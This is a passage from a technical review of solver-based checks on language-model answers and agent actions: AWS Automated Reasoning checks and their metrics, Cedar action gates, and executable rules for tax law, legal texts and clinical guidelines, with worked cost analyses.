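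**From answer to premises and conclusion.** Three language models separately translate the question and answer, using only the variables in the policy model. In this example they all produce the same result:

```
Premises     ageClass = SENIOR, isLowSeason, totalAdmissionFund = 35.4
Conclusion   not isEntryAllowed
```

ARc scores its confidence in each claim as the share of translations that imply "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion" without ruling out the premises. By default, it gives a verdict on a claim's truth only if all three translations support the claim. This check misses mistakes that all three models make.

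**From claim to verdict.** The solver looks for a situation that fits the policy and the premises but in which the visitor gets in. It finds one in which the visitor buys fifteen credits:

| | No credits | Fifteen credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Spent before tax | $32.50 | $9.00 on credits and $23.13 in cash |
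| Spent with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Ten credits would not be enough, because the total would be $37.54, and twenty would exceed half the fee. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer of "no". Both ruled out credits because credits reduce the discount, without calculating the price with credits applied.

ARc's verdict is "satisfiable", which means the answer could be true or false depending on something unstated, here whether the visitor uses credits. Most people would call the answer wrong, since the visitor asked whether a visit was possible at all. The policy model treats buying credits as a missing fact, although the visitor can choose to buy them.

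The counterexample also depends on one reading of "final expense". An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends. If the park taxed the $38.13 fee instead, the visitor would need $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can calculate the result under either reading, but only the park can say which one it meant.

### What each verdict means

ARc checks for the verdicts in a fixed order and returns the first that applies. The examples in the table use the study-leave rule from the earlier sections.

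| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "They can take it", with no sign of who "they" are |
| Untranslatable | The policy model has no variables for the text | "The canteen opens at eight" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model | Two rules conflict about the employee in question |
| Invalid | The policy and the premises entail the opposite of the conclusion | "Ben is under a final warning, so he may take leave" |
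| Valid | The policy and the premises entail the conclusion | "Dana has fourteen months of service and no final warning, so she may take leave" |
| Satisfiable | They entail neither the conclusion nor its opposite | "Dana has fourteen months of service, so she may take leave" |

A further verdict, "too complex", covers text that exceeds the size limits. "Impossible" has to come before "valid" because contradictory premises entail everything.

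A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy model's variables can express. The AWS documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. If the policy model has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, ARc might approve the claim. ARc also takes its premises from the conversation. If Dana tells the chatbot that she has fourteen months of service, the verdict is based on that figure, even if her staff file shows a different one.

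ARc returns its findings to the company's own software rather than blocking answers. That software can show the answer, rewrite it, ask the user a question or refer the case to a person.

### ARc's results on 563 answers

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. Many of the answers hold only under certain conditions. They altered some of the correct answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. The extended set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 valid answers and 186 that are not valid. They ran ARc on all 563 answers three times, for 1,689 decisions. ARc built the policy models automatically, and nobody corrected them.

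Their main measure is approval soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They aimed for at least 99%. They also report recall, the share of valid answers that a method approves. The table includes three of the methods they compared with ARc: a Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge, which reads the policy document and reasons at length before giving a verdict; SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several answers from a model; and LINC, the Prover9 pipeline by Olausson and colleagues.

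| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Approval soundness | Recall | Approvals that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% | 42.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 83.8% |
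| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 37.4% |

Only ARc and LINC reached 99%. LINC made one wrong approval, but it could not formalise the text and gave no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for ARc.

ARc did not approve about 85% of the valid answers. Requiring three translations to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. ARc approved 39 fewer wrong answers than the Sonnet judge and 492 fewer answers in total. Under the previous section's rule for weighing harms, ARc is the better choice if a wrong approval does more than 12.6 times as much harm as an unapproved answer. That is plausible for a loan offer but less so for a question about opening hours.

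### What approval soundness rewards

A checker that never approves anything has an approval soundness of 100%. A checker that approved every answer in this test would still score 67.0%, because two thirds of the answers were valid. High scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the checker approves answers.

Because 558 of the 1,689 decisions concerned answers that were not valid, approving 179 at random would produce about 59 wrong approvals and a score of 96.5%. ARc also approved 179 but was wrong 10 times, so its checking prevents most of the errors that random approval would make. The 10 wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers, since each answer went through three runs.

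The Sonnet judge came much closer to ARc. It was wrong in 7.3% of its approvals, compared with 5.6% for ARc, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Randomly withholding about three quarters of the judge's approvals would leave 179, of which about 13 would be wrong. The judge would then have an approval soundness of 99.2% and a recall of 14.7%, almost the same as ARc. ARc's higher score on this test therefore comes mostly from approving less often.

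An and colleagues acknowledge that approval soundness rewards abstention and is incomplete without recall. They chose it over precision, the share of approvals that are right, after customers who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day said they wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. A chatbot that wrongly promises many people a loan at 0% interest does real harm, whereas an unapproved answer can still be rewritten or passed to a member of staff. This is a good reason to prefer caution, but approval soundness is still not the same as accuracy.

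AWS's public descriptions blur that difference. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the table, ARc detects 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy is 42.4%, below the 67.0% for approving everything. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses a similar phrase without specifying the measure.

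Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) write in *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS blog post, that more than 99% of the answers ARc marked valid in the ConditionalQA test were valid. An and colleagues' table gives 94.4% for that rate.

The claim could still be true in actual use, because the share of approvals that are right depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose that 95% of a chatbot's 100,000 monthly answers are correct and that ARc approves right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test. It would approve about 14,200 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, so 99.4% of its approvals would be right. It would leave nearly 86,000 answers unapproved. But An and colleagues point out that the altered answers in the test may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. ARc could approve real mistakes at a quite different rate.

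### How people correct a policy model

The tests above used policy models as the language model wrote them, without corrections. AWS expects customers to correct their models before relying on them, a step An and colleagues call vetting. ARc offers several kinds of help with this. A program looks for unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Reviewers who don't read SMT-LIB can see each rule in English, which ARc produces from fixed templates so that a language model cannot introduce new errors. AWS also provides a fidelity report that links each rule and variable to the statements it came from.

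A reviewer who reads rules one by one can miss how they interact, so ARc also generates test cases. The solver produces a situation that the policy model allows, and the reviewer decides whether it could really happen. For example, a situation in which an employee under a final warning takes study leave would reveal a missing exception. Reviewers can also write questions and answers with the verdicts they expect. If one of these tests fails, the fault may be in the policy model or in the translation of the test into logic. The solver's cases are already in logical form, so a mismatch there suggests a fault in the policy model.

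An and colleagues tried this on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage lists exceptions, such as passengers denied boarding. The language model did not connect the two passages and wrote two conflicting rules. When a question came from a passenger who had been denied boarding, ARc returned "impossible" and displayed both rules.

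Other problems came from gaps in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. It also doesn't specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Only someone who speaks for the airline can settle these questions.

The revision took several person-hours. On 62 test cases, it had these effects:

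| Policy model | Valid answers approved, of 44 | Recall | Wrong approvals, of 18 | Approval soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 11 | 25.0% | 2 | 96.8% |
| After vetting | 20 | 45.5% | 0 | 100% |

The rise in recall is encouraging, but the reviewers used some of the test cases while making corrections and held back only about a third. Zero wrong approvals in 18 chances is weak evidence of a low error rate, because a checker that wrongly approved 15% of bad answers would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If the held-back cases included six bad answers, a checker with a 39% error rate would have about the same chance of making no mistakes on those. Testing more bad answers, written after the revision was complete, would give a much better estimate.

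Long policies need more of this work. An and colleagues ran the automatic step on a 274-page document with about 500 tokens per page. It produced 600 data types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and the number of rules grew steadily with the number of pages. They measured the size of this policy model but not how faithfully it represents the document. At one minute per rule, a reviewer would need more than 24 hours to read every rule once, without checking how the rules interact. An and colleagues also warn that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalise without human help.

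### Rewriting answers that fail the check

ARc approves so few answers at first that its practical value depends heavily on what happens to the others. Its verdict comes with feedback that a language model can use to rewrite the answer. For "valid" and "invalid", ARc lists the rules responsible. For "satisfiable", it gives one situation in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

In the park example, the two situations differ in the use of credits. A model could rewrite the answer as "Without credits, $35.40 is not enough", which the policy entails. ARc should approve that answer, even though it doesn't tell the visitor that fifteen credits would solve the problem.

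An and colleagues tested rewriting on customer policies from six businesses, using vetted policy models. The share of answers that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Within five rounds, rewriting produced an approved answer for 83.3% of the cases first judged invalid and 68.8% of those judged satisfiable, but for only 24.6% of those judged ambiguous and none of those judged impossible. If the policy model lacks a variable, has two that overlap or contains contradictory rules, someone has to correct it, because rewriting the answer won't help.

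With unvetted policy models, the gains were smaller. On ConditionalQA-logic, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. ARc eventually approved an answer to only one of the 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents, while four other methods, all based on language-model judges, approved answers to between 9 and 14.

In both experiments, ARc decided whether a rewritten answer counted as a success. An and colleagues also had a panel of three language models judge the final ConditionalQA-logic answers. By their figures, the panel rejected about two in five of the answers that ARc had approved. The panel recognised only a third of the valid answers in the main test, so many of its rejections may be mistakes. Human reviewers would have to read the rewritten answers to determine which are valid.

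Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three language models translate the text. An answer that needs three rewrites goes through four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, not counting the time to write each new version. That delay may be acceptable for an email about a refund but is slow for a live conversation.

ARc could save a lot of money on human review, but the amount depends almost entirely on how many answers still need a person. Buliani and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 short answers a month costs $13.60, whereas having people review them all would cost $80,000, at 50 answers an hour and $40 per hour. That comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing the answers that ARc does not approve. Even if rewriting raised the approved share to 46%, having people review the other 54,000 would cost $43,200 a month on the same assumptions.

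### Rules in an agent's instructions

Some AI systems, called agents, also take actions such as issuing refunds, booking appointments or changing records. They do this through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A company can put its rules into the agent's instructions, or have a separate program check each call against those rules before it runs.

Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) take the former approach in *VERAFI* ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence"). Their agent answers questions about company accounts using a calculator, a Python interpreter and web search. They used ARc's translation step to produce more than 80 rules, such as the rule that return on assets equals net income divided by average total assets. The agent receives rules in its prompt and checks its own work against them, but no solver checks the result. The prompt also tells the agent not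 to mention rule numbers or validation details, so the answer does not show which rules it applied.

Adding the rules raised factual correctness from 90.4% to 94.7%, according to a language-model judge. The test appears to have had about 21 questions, because the published share of questions with a relevant passage in the top three results is a multiple of 1/21 for every search method. If so, the gain is equivalent to less than one question. The tools and web search raised the score much more, from 52.4% to 90.4%.

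An and colleagues saw a similarly modest effect when they gave their panel of judges rules in place of the source document. Approval soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. A rule in a prompt can influence a model, but the model may still misapply or ignore it.

### Checking an action before it runs

The alternative is a gate outside the agent. AWS offers one that applies rules in Cedar, a language it designed for access permissions. A Cedar rule specifies who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. Customers can write the rules themselves or have a language model draft them from ordinary text. In simplified form, a shop might use these two:

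```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when   { context.amount <= 100 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when   { context.disputed };
```

The gate blocks any action that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule:

| Proposed action | Rules that apply | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 on an undisputed order | permit | allow |
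| Refund $80 on a disputed order | permit and forbid | block |
| Refund $150 on an undisputed order | none | block |
| Delete a customer's account | none | block |

A tool call is easier to check than a chatbot's answer because it already has named fields and values. The gate therefore doesn't need a language model to interpret the agent's request, which removes the translation step that makes ARc slow and cautious. A solver can also check the rules for mistakes in their form before anyone uses them. Buliani and colleagues list rules that allow every request, refuse every request, or have no effect.

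AWS announced a broader service, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026 and offers it as a preview. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of an AI agent's past tool calls. A solver flags conflicting rules and looks for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before approving a new rule, the company's staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

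According to the analyst Frank Dickson in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the solver checks the orders in which an agent could make its calls, and a rule can depend on what has already happened during a task. This matters because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's view that such proofs make repeated testing unnecessary. A proof covers cases that no tester thought of, but it applies to the rules as written, so people still have to test whether the rules express what the company wants.

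A gate decides whether a proposed action is allowed, given the rules and facts it receives. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate that uses the proof checker Lean, decides whether a tool call is allowed based on a policy that people have reviewed, a trusted record of the current state, and the history of earlier actions. An allowed action may still be unwise or unhelpful, because the gate does not check whether the action serves the customer.

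A policy check can give the wrong result if the facts it receives are wrong, as in any other pipeline that reasons from premises. *interwhen* (2026) turns a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the original payment source into a check in Lean. The refund's destination comes from the tool call, but a language model reads the original payment source from the conversation. If the model misreads it, the check can approve a wrong refund or block a correct one. A company can avoid this by taking the payment source from its order database, if the database is accurate.

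The guarantee also depends on every relevant action passing through the gate and each tool working as described. Some policies don't fit the format. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, notes that a finance department can set a refund limit as a rule, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. Dickson adds that proving a rulebook is consistent doesn't show that it is right.

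People find it hard to judge whether a policy is right, even when it is short and formal. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied access policies for cloud systems, where administrators often struggle to tell exactly what a policy permits. Language models explained the policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough to be reliable. The researchers therefore built a tool that first derives an exact description of the permitted requests. A language model then simplifies the description, and the tool counts requests to measure how closely the simpler version matches. If the match falls below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact version instead. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of checking a policy change.

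## Executable rules in law, tax and medicine

Tax advisers, courts and hospitals usually have to work with rules that someone else wrote, so they can't rewrite a rule that is hard to formalise, as a company can with its refund policy. Developers still build solver pipelines for these fields because errors can have serious consequences, decisions often need a justification, which the law sometimes requires, and the rules already exist in writing, many in if-then form.

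Researchers wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and hospitals had specialized computer languages for clinical rules by the early 1990s. Language models can now read the description of a case, such as an account of a taxpayer's circumstances or a clinic note, and also draft the rules.

### Formalising the rules once or for every case

Experts can formalise the rules once, so that the model only has to turn each new case into facts, or the model can translate the relevant rules again for every case. Expert rules are expensive to write, and a mistake in one affects every case that depends on it, but a single correction fixes them all. Translating the rules for each case requires almost no preparation and works on new legislation the day it appears. However, every case brings a new chance of error, and the model may translate the same section of tax law differently for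 two taxpayers.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala for experts who formalise law by hand. *Catala* (2021) describes a method in which a lawyer and a programmer work together on one document, with each passage of law next to the code that implements it. The lawyer doesn't write code but can settle what an ambiguous passage means while the programmer is working on it.

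Catala also lets programmers state a general rule and then add exceptions, as statutes do. One of its test texts, section 121 of the US tax code, lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income. A later passage raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. The programmer writes the lower limit as the general rule and the higher one as an exception, each beside the passage it comes from. If the exception applies, its value replaces the general one. If two exceptions conflict and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. In Dana's leave rule, which uses classical logic, the exception had to be added to the general rule as an extra condition.

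A compiler turns Catala code into a runnable program, and the researchers used the proof assistant F* to prove the compiler's core steps correct. The proof does not establish that the code matches the statute, which only the lawyer and programmer can check.

Commercial tax software usually works differently. The law professor Sarah Lawsky told Communications of the ACM that it "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way". Government tax forms already turn the law into a procedure, but they do not translate it directly.

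The main obstacle to hand-written rules is labour. Translating statutes by hand takes so much work that Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark for models that write Catala code. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where experts from several disciplines have to map ambiguous wording to strict logic and standard medical terms.

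### One hundred tax cases in Prolog

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared hand-written rules with rules written by a model and put a price on the mistakes. They used SARA, a dataset with nine sections of US federal tax law and 376 invented cases. Its creators edited the law to remove ambiguity and translated everything into Prolog by hand, so the correct answers are known. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar. They tested three methods:

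- **Direct answer.** The model reads the law and the case and calculates the tax in text.
- **Model writes everything.** The model writes the relevant rules and the facts in Prolog, and Prolog calculates the tax.
- **Hand-written rules.** The model translates only the facts of the case. Its prompt includes the five most similar cases from the other 99, with their hand-written translations.

Both Prolog methods abstain if the program fails to run, takes more than ten seconds or doesn't return an amount. A stricter version also abstains unless two independent attempts give the same amount.

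| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model writes everything | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-written rules, two attempts agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 | Model writes everything | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
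| o3 | Hand-written rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Model writes everything | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-written rules, two attempts agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

Hand-written rules gave three models their highest number of correct answers, but did not help every model. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, rose from 22 correct direct answers to 78, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 to 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning interferes with the simpler task of imitating the example translations. When the models had to write the rules as well, the four with 32 or 70 billion parameters each solved at most two cases.

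Newer models have narrowed the gap between answering directly and using Prolog. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with hand-written rules. GPT-4o gave the right amount in 10.4% of cases directly and 82.3% with Prolog, while GPT-5.1 scored 82.3% and 83.3%. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, all the models did better without Prolog. Some of them may have seen the answers, because SARA has been public since 2020. When asked to choose between an original SARA text and close paraphrases of it, Gemini 3 Pro picked the original at a rate of at least 90.5% after a correction for chance, compared with 24.5% to 29% for GPT-4o.

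### How Jurayj and colleagues price an error

The last column of the table comes from these charges, averaged over the 100 cases:

| Outcome | Charge |
|---|---|
| Tax overstated | the amount overstated |
| Tax understated by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the true amount | 20% of the shortfall, the US penalty |
| Tax understated by less | nothing |
| Abstention | $270, what the average American spends on filing |

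The average is the lowest price a tax service could charge if it paid for its own mistakes and sent every abstention to an expert. It leaves out the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question. A service that always abstained would have to charge $270, and one that always answered "$0" would have to charge $16,227.

Separating the charges shows that a few errors matter far more than the rest. GPT-5 with hand-written rules abstained five times, which cost $1,350, or $13.50 per case. Its nine wrong answers therefore cost only $228 in total. Requiring a second attempt to agree cut the wrong answers to six, but those six also cost $228, and five more abstentions nearly doubled the price. (The paper's discussion links the $15.78 to two matching attempts, but ten abstentions alone would cost $27 per case.)

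GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers cost about $23,400. With a second attempt, it gave five, which cost $228 in total, so the extra abstentions were well worth it. But one or two large errors can decide such a comparison, and the margin of error on GPT-4.1's $247.99 is $342.

The charges also reflect the taxpayer's point of view. A tax authority would not treat a $4,000 underpayment as free.

### Expected cost per case

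The same reasoning works outside tax if the formula includes the cost of writing the rules:

**expected cost per case = e × L + a × R + F ÷ N**

Here e is the share of cases with a wrong answer, L is the average cost of a wrong answer, a is the share of abstentions, and R is the cost of an expert's review. F is the fixed cost of formalising and checking the rules, and N is the number of cases that use them. For GPT-5, the tax results give these values:

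| Method | e | L | a | R | Cost before F ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes everything | 13% | $237.85 | 34% | $270 | $122.72 |
| Hand-written rules | 9% | $25.33 | 5% | $270 | $15.78 |

Hand-written rules save $106.94 per case. If writing and checking them costs $200,000, they pay for themselves after 200,000 ÷ 106.94, or about 1,870 cases. Compared with having o3 write everything, which costs $47.43 per case, they save only $31.65 per case and need about 6,320 cases to break even. A national income tax has millions of cases a year, but a rarely claimed benefit might never have enough.

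Requiring GPT-5's two attempts to agree, which lost money on tax returns, would also be worthwhile where errors cost more. If each wrong answer cost $10,000, as a serious medical mistake might, the requirement would save 3% × $10,000 = $300 per case, while the extra abstentions would still cost $13.50.

### Words that no rule fully defines

SARA uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity, but real law relies on words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "good faith" that have no complete definition. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. In his example, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but its wording alone doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car.

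Suppose a landlord may enter a flat after giving reasonable notice. A formal version can define the term or leave it undefined:

```
Defined     for every x:  DaysNotice(x) >= 14  ->  ReasonableNotice(x)
            for every x:  ReasonableNotice(x)  ->  MayEnter(x)

Undefined   for every x:  ReasonableNotice(x)  ->  MayEnter(x)
```

If the encoded rule defines reasonable notice as fourteen days, the solver can prove that a landlord who gave fourteen days' notice may enter. The proof is valid, but the fourteen-day premise is not in the law, and a tenant who was in hospital at the time could dispute it. Without that definition, a first-order prover returns "unknown" until someone decides whether the notice was reasonable.

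Even with ordinary contract language, a conclusion often depends on an unstated assumption. *Know Your Limits* relabelled 400 examples from ContractNLI using strict entailment, and 71 changed from "entailed" to "neutral". In one, the recipient could use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Under the original label, this ruled out any purpose not stated in the agreement, but that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text was sufficient or an assumption was missing.

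### Logitext leaves the open terms to the model

*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* uses a language called Logitext, in which a person marks which clauses in a document need judgement and how they are logically connected. A language model judges those clauses in their ordinary wording, and Z3 handles the logical connections.

One example is a content policy. A message is disruptive if it addresses a group (C1), if a trait such as ethnicity or gender defines that group (C2), and if the message shows bias (C3), violence (C4) or genocide (C5):

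```
disruptive = C1 and C2 and (C3 or C4 or C5)
```

For each message, the model labels each clause true or false, and Z3 computes the result. Logitext can also generate test messages for a policy. Z3 selects a permitted combination of true and false clauses, the model writes a message to match, and the model checks each clause in further calls. If several revisions fail, Z3 excludes that combination and tries another. A solver is useful because even GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could list.

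The results on legal questions are mixed. The table gives accuracy on five tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, with 100 questions each:

| Task | Model with examples | Model writes and runs code | Logitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a warranty | 50% | 19% | 61% |
| Federal jurisdiction over parties from different states | 76% | 35% | 83% |
| Housing law | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Supply chains, verification | 58% | 2% | 59% |
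| Supply chains, certification | 72% | 57% | 33% |

Logitext won four of the five tasks but lost the last by so much that its average was 59.2%, below the 61.2% of the model given examples. Most of its errors came from misjudged clauses. In an earlier, smaller run, the model sometimes misjudged part of a passage but still got the right answer by reading the passage as a whole. The annotations also contained mistakes, such as treating a list of examples as a list of requirements.

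Logitext gives up part of the solver's guarantee in return for covering more text. Z3 still combines the judgements correctly, and a reviewer can see which clause decided the outcome. But the record for that clause contains only the model's judgement, which no one can prove from the premises. A result of "unsatisfiable" normally means that no solution exists, but in Logitext it can also mean that the model failed to write a suitable message before the system stopped trying.

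### Financial penalties in Taiwan

Capital requirements for insurers leave less to judgement, because many of them are thresholds. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) had a language model translate financial law and the facts of 87 real penalty cases from Taiwan into code for Z3. Reviewers found the first version correct in 75 cases (86.2%). The model then revised the code for the other 12 until it passed.

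In one case, an insurer's capital was 111.09% of the amount at risk. In simplified form, the law and the facts were:

```
Level 3          <->  ratio at least 50 and below 150
Level 2 measures <->  plan submitted and plan carried out
Level 3 measures <->  Level 2 measures and person removed and asset approved
Penalty           if  Level 3 and not Level 3 measures

Facts             ratio = 111.09, plan submitted, plan not carried out
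```

Z3 tests whether the law, the facts and "no penalty" can all be true at once. They can't, so the insurer is in breach, and Z3 identifies the statements that conflict. Hsia and colleagues then used Z3 to find the smallest change to the facts that would avoid the penalty, with the law held fixed. The change it found was to carry out the plan.

That advice is incomplete under the rules as written. A Level 3 company must also have removed a person and obtained approval for an asset. The listed facts include neither, and the solver can assign any value to a fact the case omits. Z3 could therefore treat the insurer as having already done both. A compliance officer would need to see those assumptions next to the recommendation.

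The test also can't show how often the system would flag a company that had done nothing wrong, because the regulator had penalised all 87. If Z3 finds no breach, the system treats the code as faulty and has the model rewrite it. This is reasonable when the breach is already known, but it would be unsafe for screening new cases.

Two of the headline figures should be read with similar caution. The solver scored 100% at finding changes that would avoid a penalty, against 33% for a language model alone, but the answers were checked against the solver's own results. The solver also listed a case's violations in 0.02 seconds, while the language model took 7 seconds. But writing the code took another 37 seconds, so the solver would save time only from the sixth such question about the same case.

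### Cancer guidelines as programs

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes many of its clinical recommendations as if-then statements. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 turn the guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into answer-set programs. The model first listed the medical terms, then the predicates, then the rules. One rule recommends considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain.

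Every rule ran, but three clinicians who compared them with the guidelines rated only 54.8% of the lung-cancer rules correct. Most errors were omissions. Some rules omitted the word "urgent", and the model could not express the order of steps in "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct". The pancreatic rules were better, perhaps because all the examples in the prompt came from that guideline.

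Gupta and colleagues then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions, which the model turned into facts. On average, 89.4% of the recommendations the system applied were correct, and it applied 76.6% of those it should have. They attribute most of the errors to missing or superfluous patient facts. However, the system missed one recommendation for all seven patients to whom it should have applied, which accounts for 7 of the 18 omissions. Such a consistent failure is easy to find with a test, and fixing it once would help every later patient. The 20 descriptions triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest may contain similar faults.

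Gaps in medical records are particularly dangerous because answer-set programs use a closed-world reading, which treats anything not stated or derivable as false. A rule for patients "without jaundice" would also apply to a patient whose jaundice the doctor forgot to record.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, measured how bad inputs affect rules that people had already checked. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the rules, and the researchers tested and reviewed them. In the lung-cancer test, a small model extracts the patient's details, the rules determine the cancer's stage and choose one of nine treatment scenarios, and the model writes the treatment plan.

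Lu and colleagues first gave the rules and a model the same patient details and the correct stage, and compared their choices with the scenarios in clinicians' plans:

| Method of choosing the scenario | Agreement with clinicians' plans |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's criteria for each scenario | 59.5% |
| Model with the criteria and step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
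| Rules | 79.9% |

When the system had to work out the stage from the patient record, the rules' agreement fell to 67.0%. It fell to 24.7% when the same rules were given a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. Poor inputs could therefore lower agreement by more than twice the roughly 20 percentage points that good rules added. Across the models and languages tested, the full system determined the exact stage in at most 31.9% of cases. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones would probably extract the details better. But extraction also caused all the remaining errors in CPUNeSy's test of medical calculators.

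The rules greatly reduced computing. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the system took 1.1 seconds and two model calls per case. A system in which several models discuss each case took 152.3 seconds and about 21 calls, with almost the same accuracy (69.4% against 69.7%).

### Keeping the rules up to date

Updating code to match changes in French tax law can take different amounts of work. Bloomberg Law's *France MOF Announces Individual Income Tax Filing Deadlines, Information for 2025 Returns* (2026) reports that income-tax brackets rose by 0.9%, a change that requires editing a few numbers in the code. Bloomberg Tax's *France Tax Agency Updates Administrative Doctrines on Taxable, Exempt Individual Income* (2026) reports that France also abolished some exemptions, including one for salaries associated with the Legion of Honour. Removing an exemption requires deleting a rule and checking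 everything that referred to it.

The largest change was to the rules on value-added tax, which moved to a new legal code on 1 September 2026. DLA Piper's *Transfer of VAT provisions from the French Tax Code* (2026) explains that the government renumbered all the provisions, redrafted many of them and added principles from European case law. Every link between a formal rule and its source needs replacing. Catala's layout makes the affected program code easier to find, but a lawyer still has to read it and decide whether the new wording of the law changes the meaning.

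Old versions of the rules must also remain available. The new income-tax brackets apply to income from 2025, so a person who corrects a 2024 return needs the previous ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a language that extends Catala with time, duties and permissions, so that a rule can specify when an obligation applies.

Maintenance adds to F in the cost formula. If maintenance costs $50,000 a year and each case saves $106.94, it would take about 470 cases a year to cover that cost.

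A model that reads the current law for every case avoids this expense, but it may still rely on the old law it learned in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by changing numbers and dates in SARA's statutes, and in some versions also the figures in the cases. These are the average scores of their twelve models:

| Question | Method | Original | Law changed | Law and cases changed |
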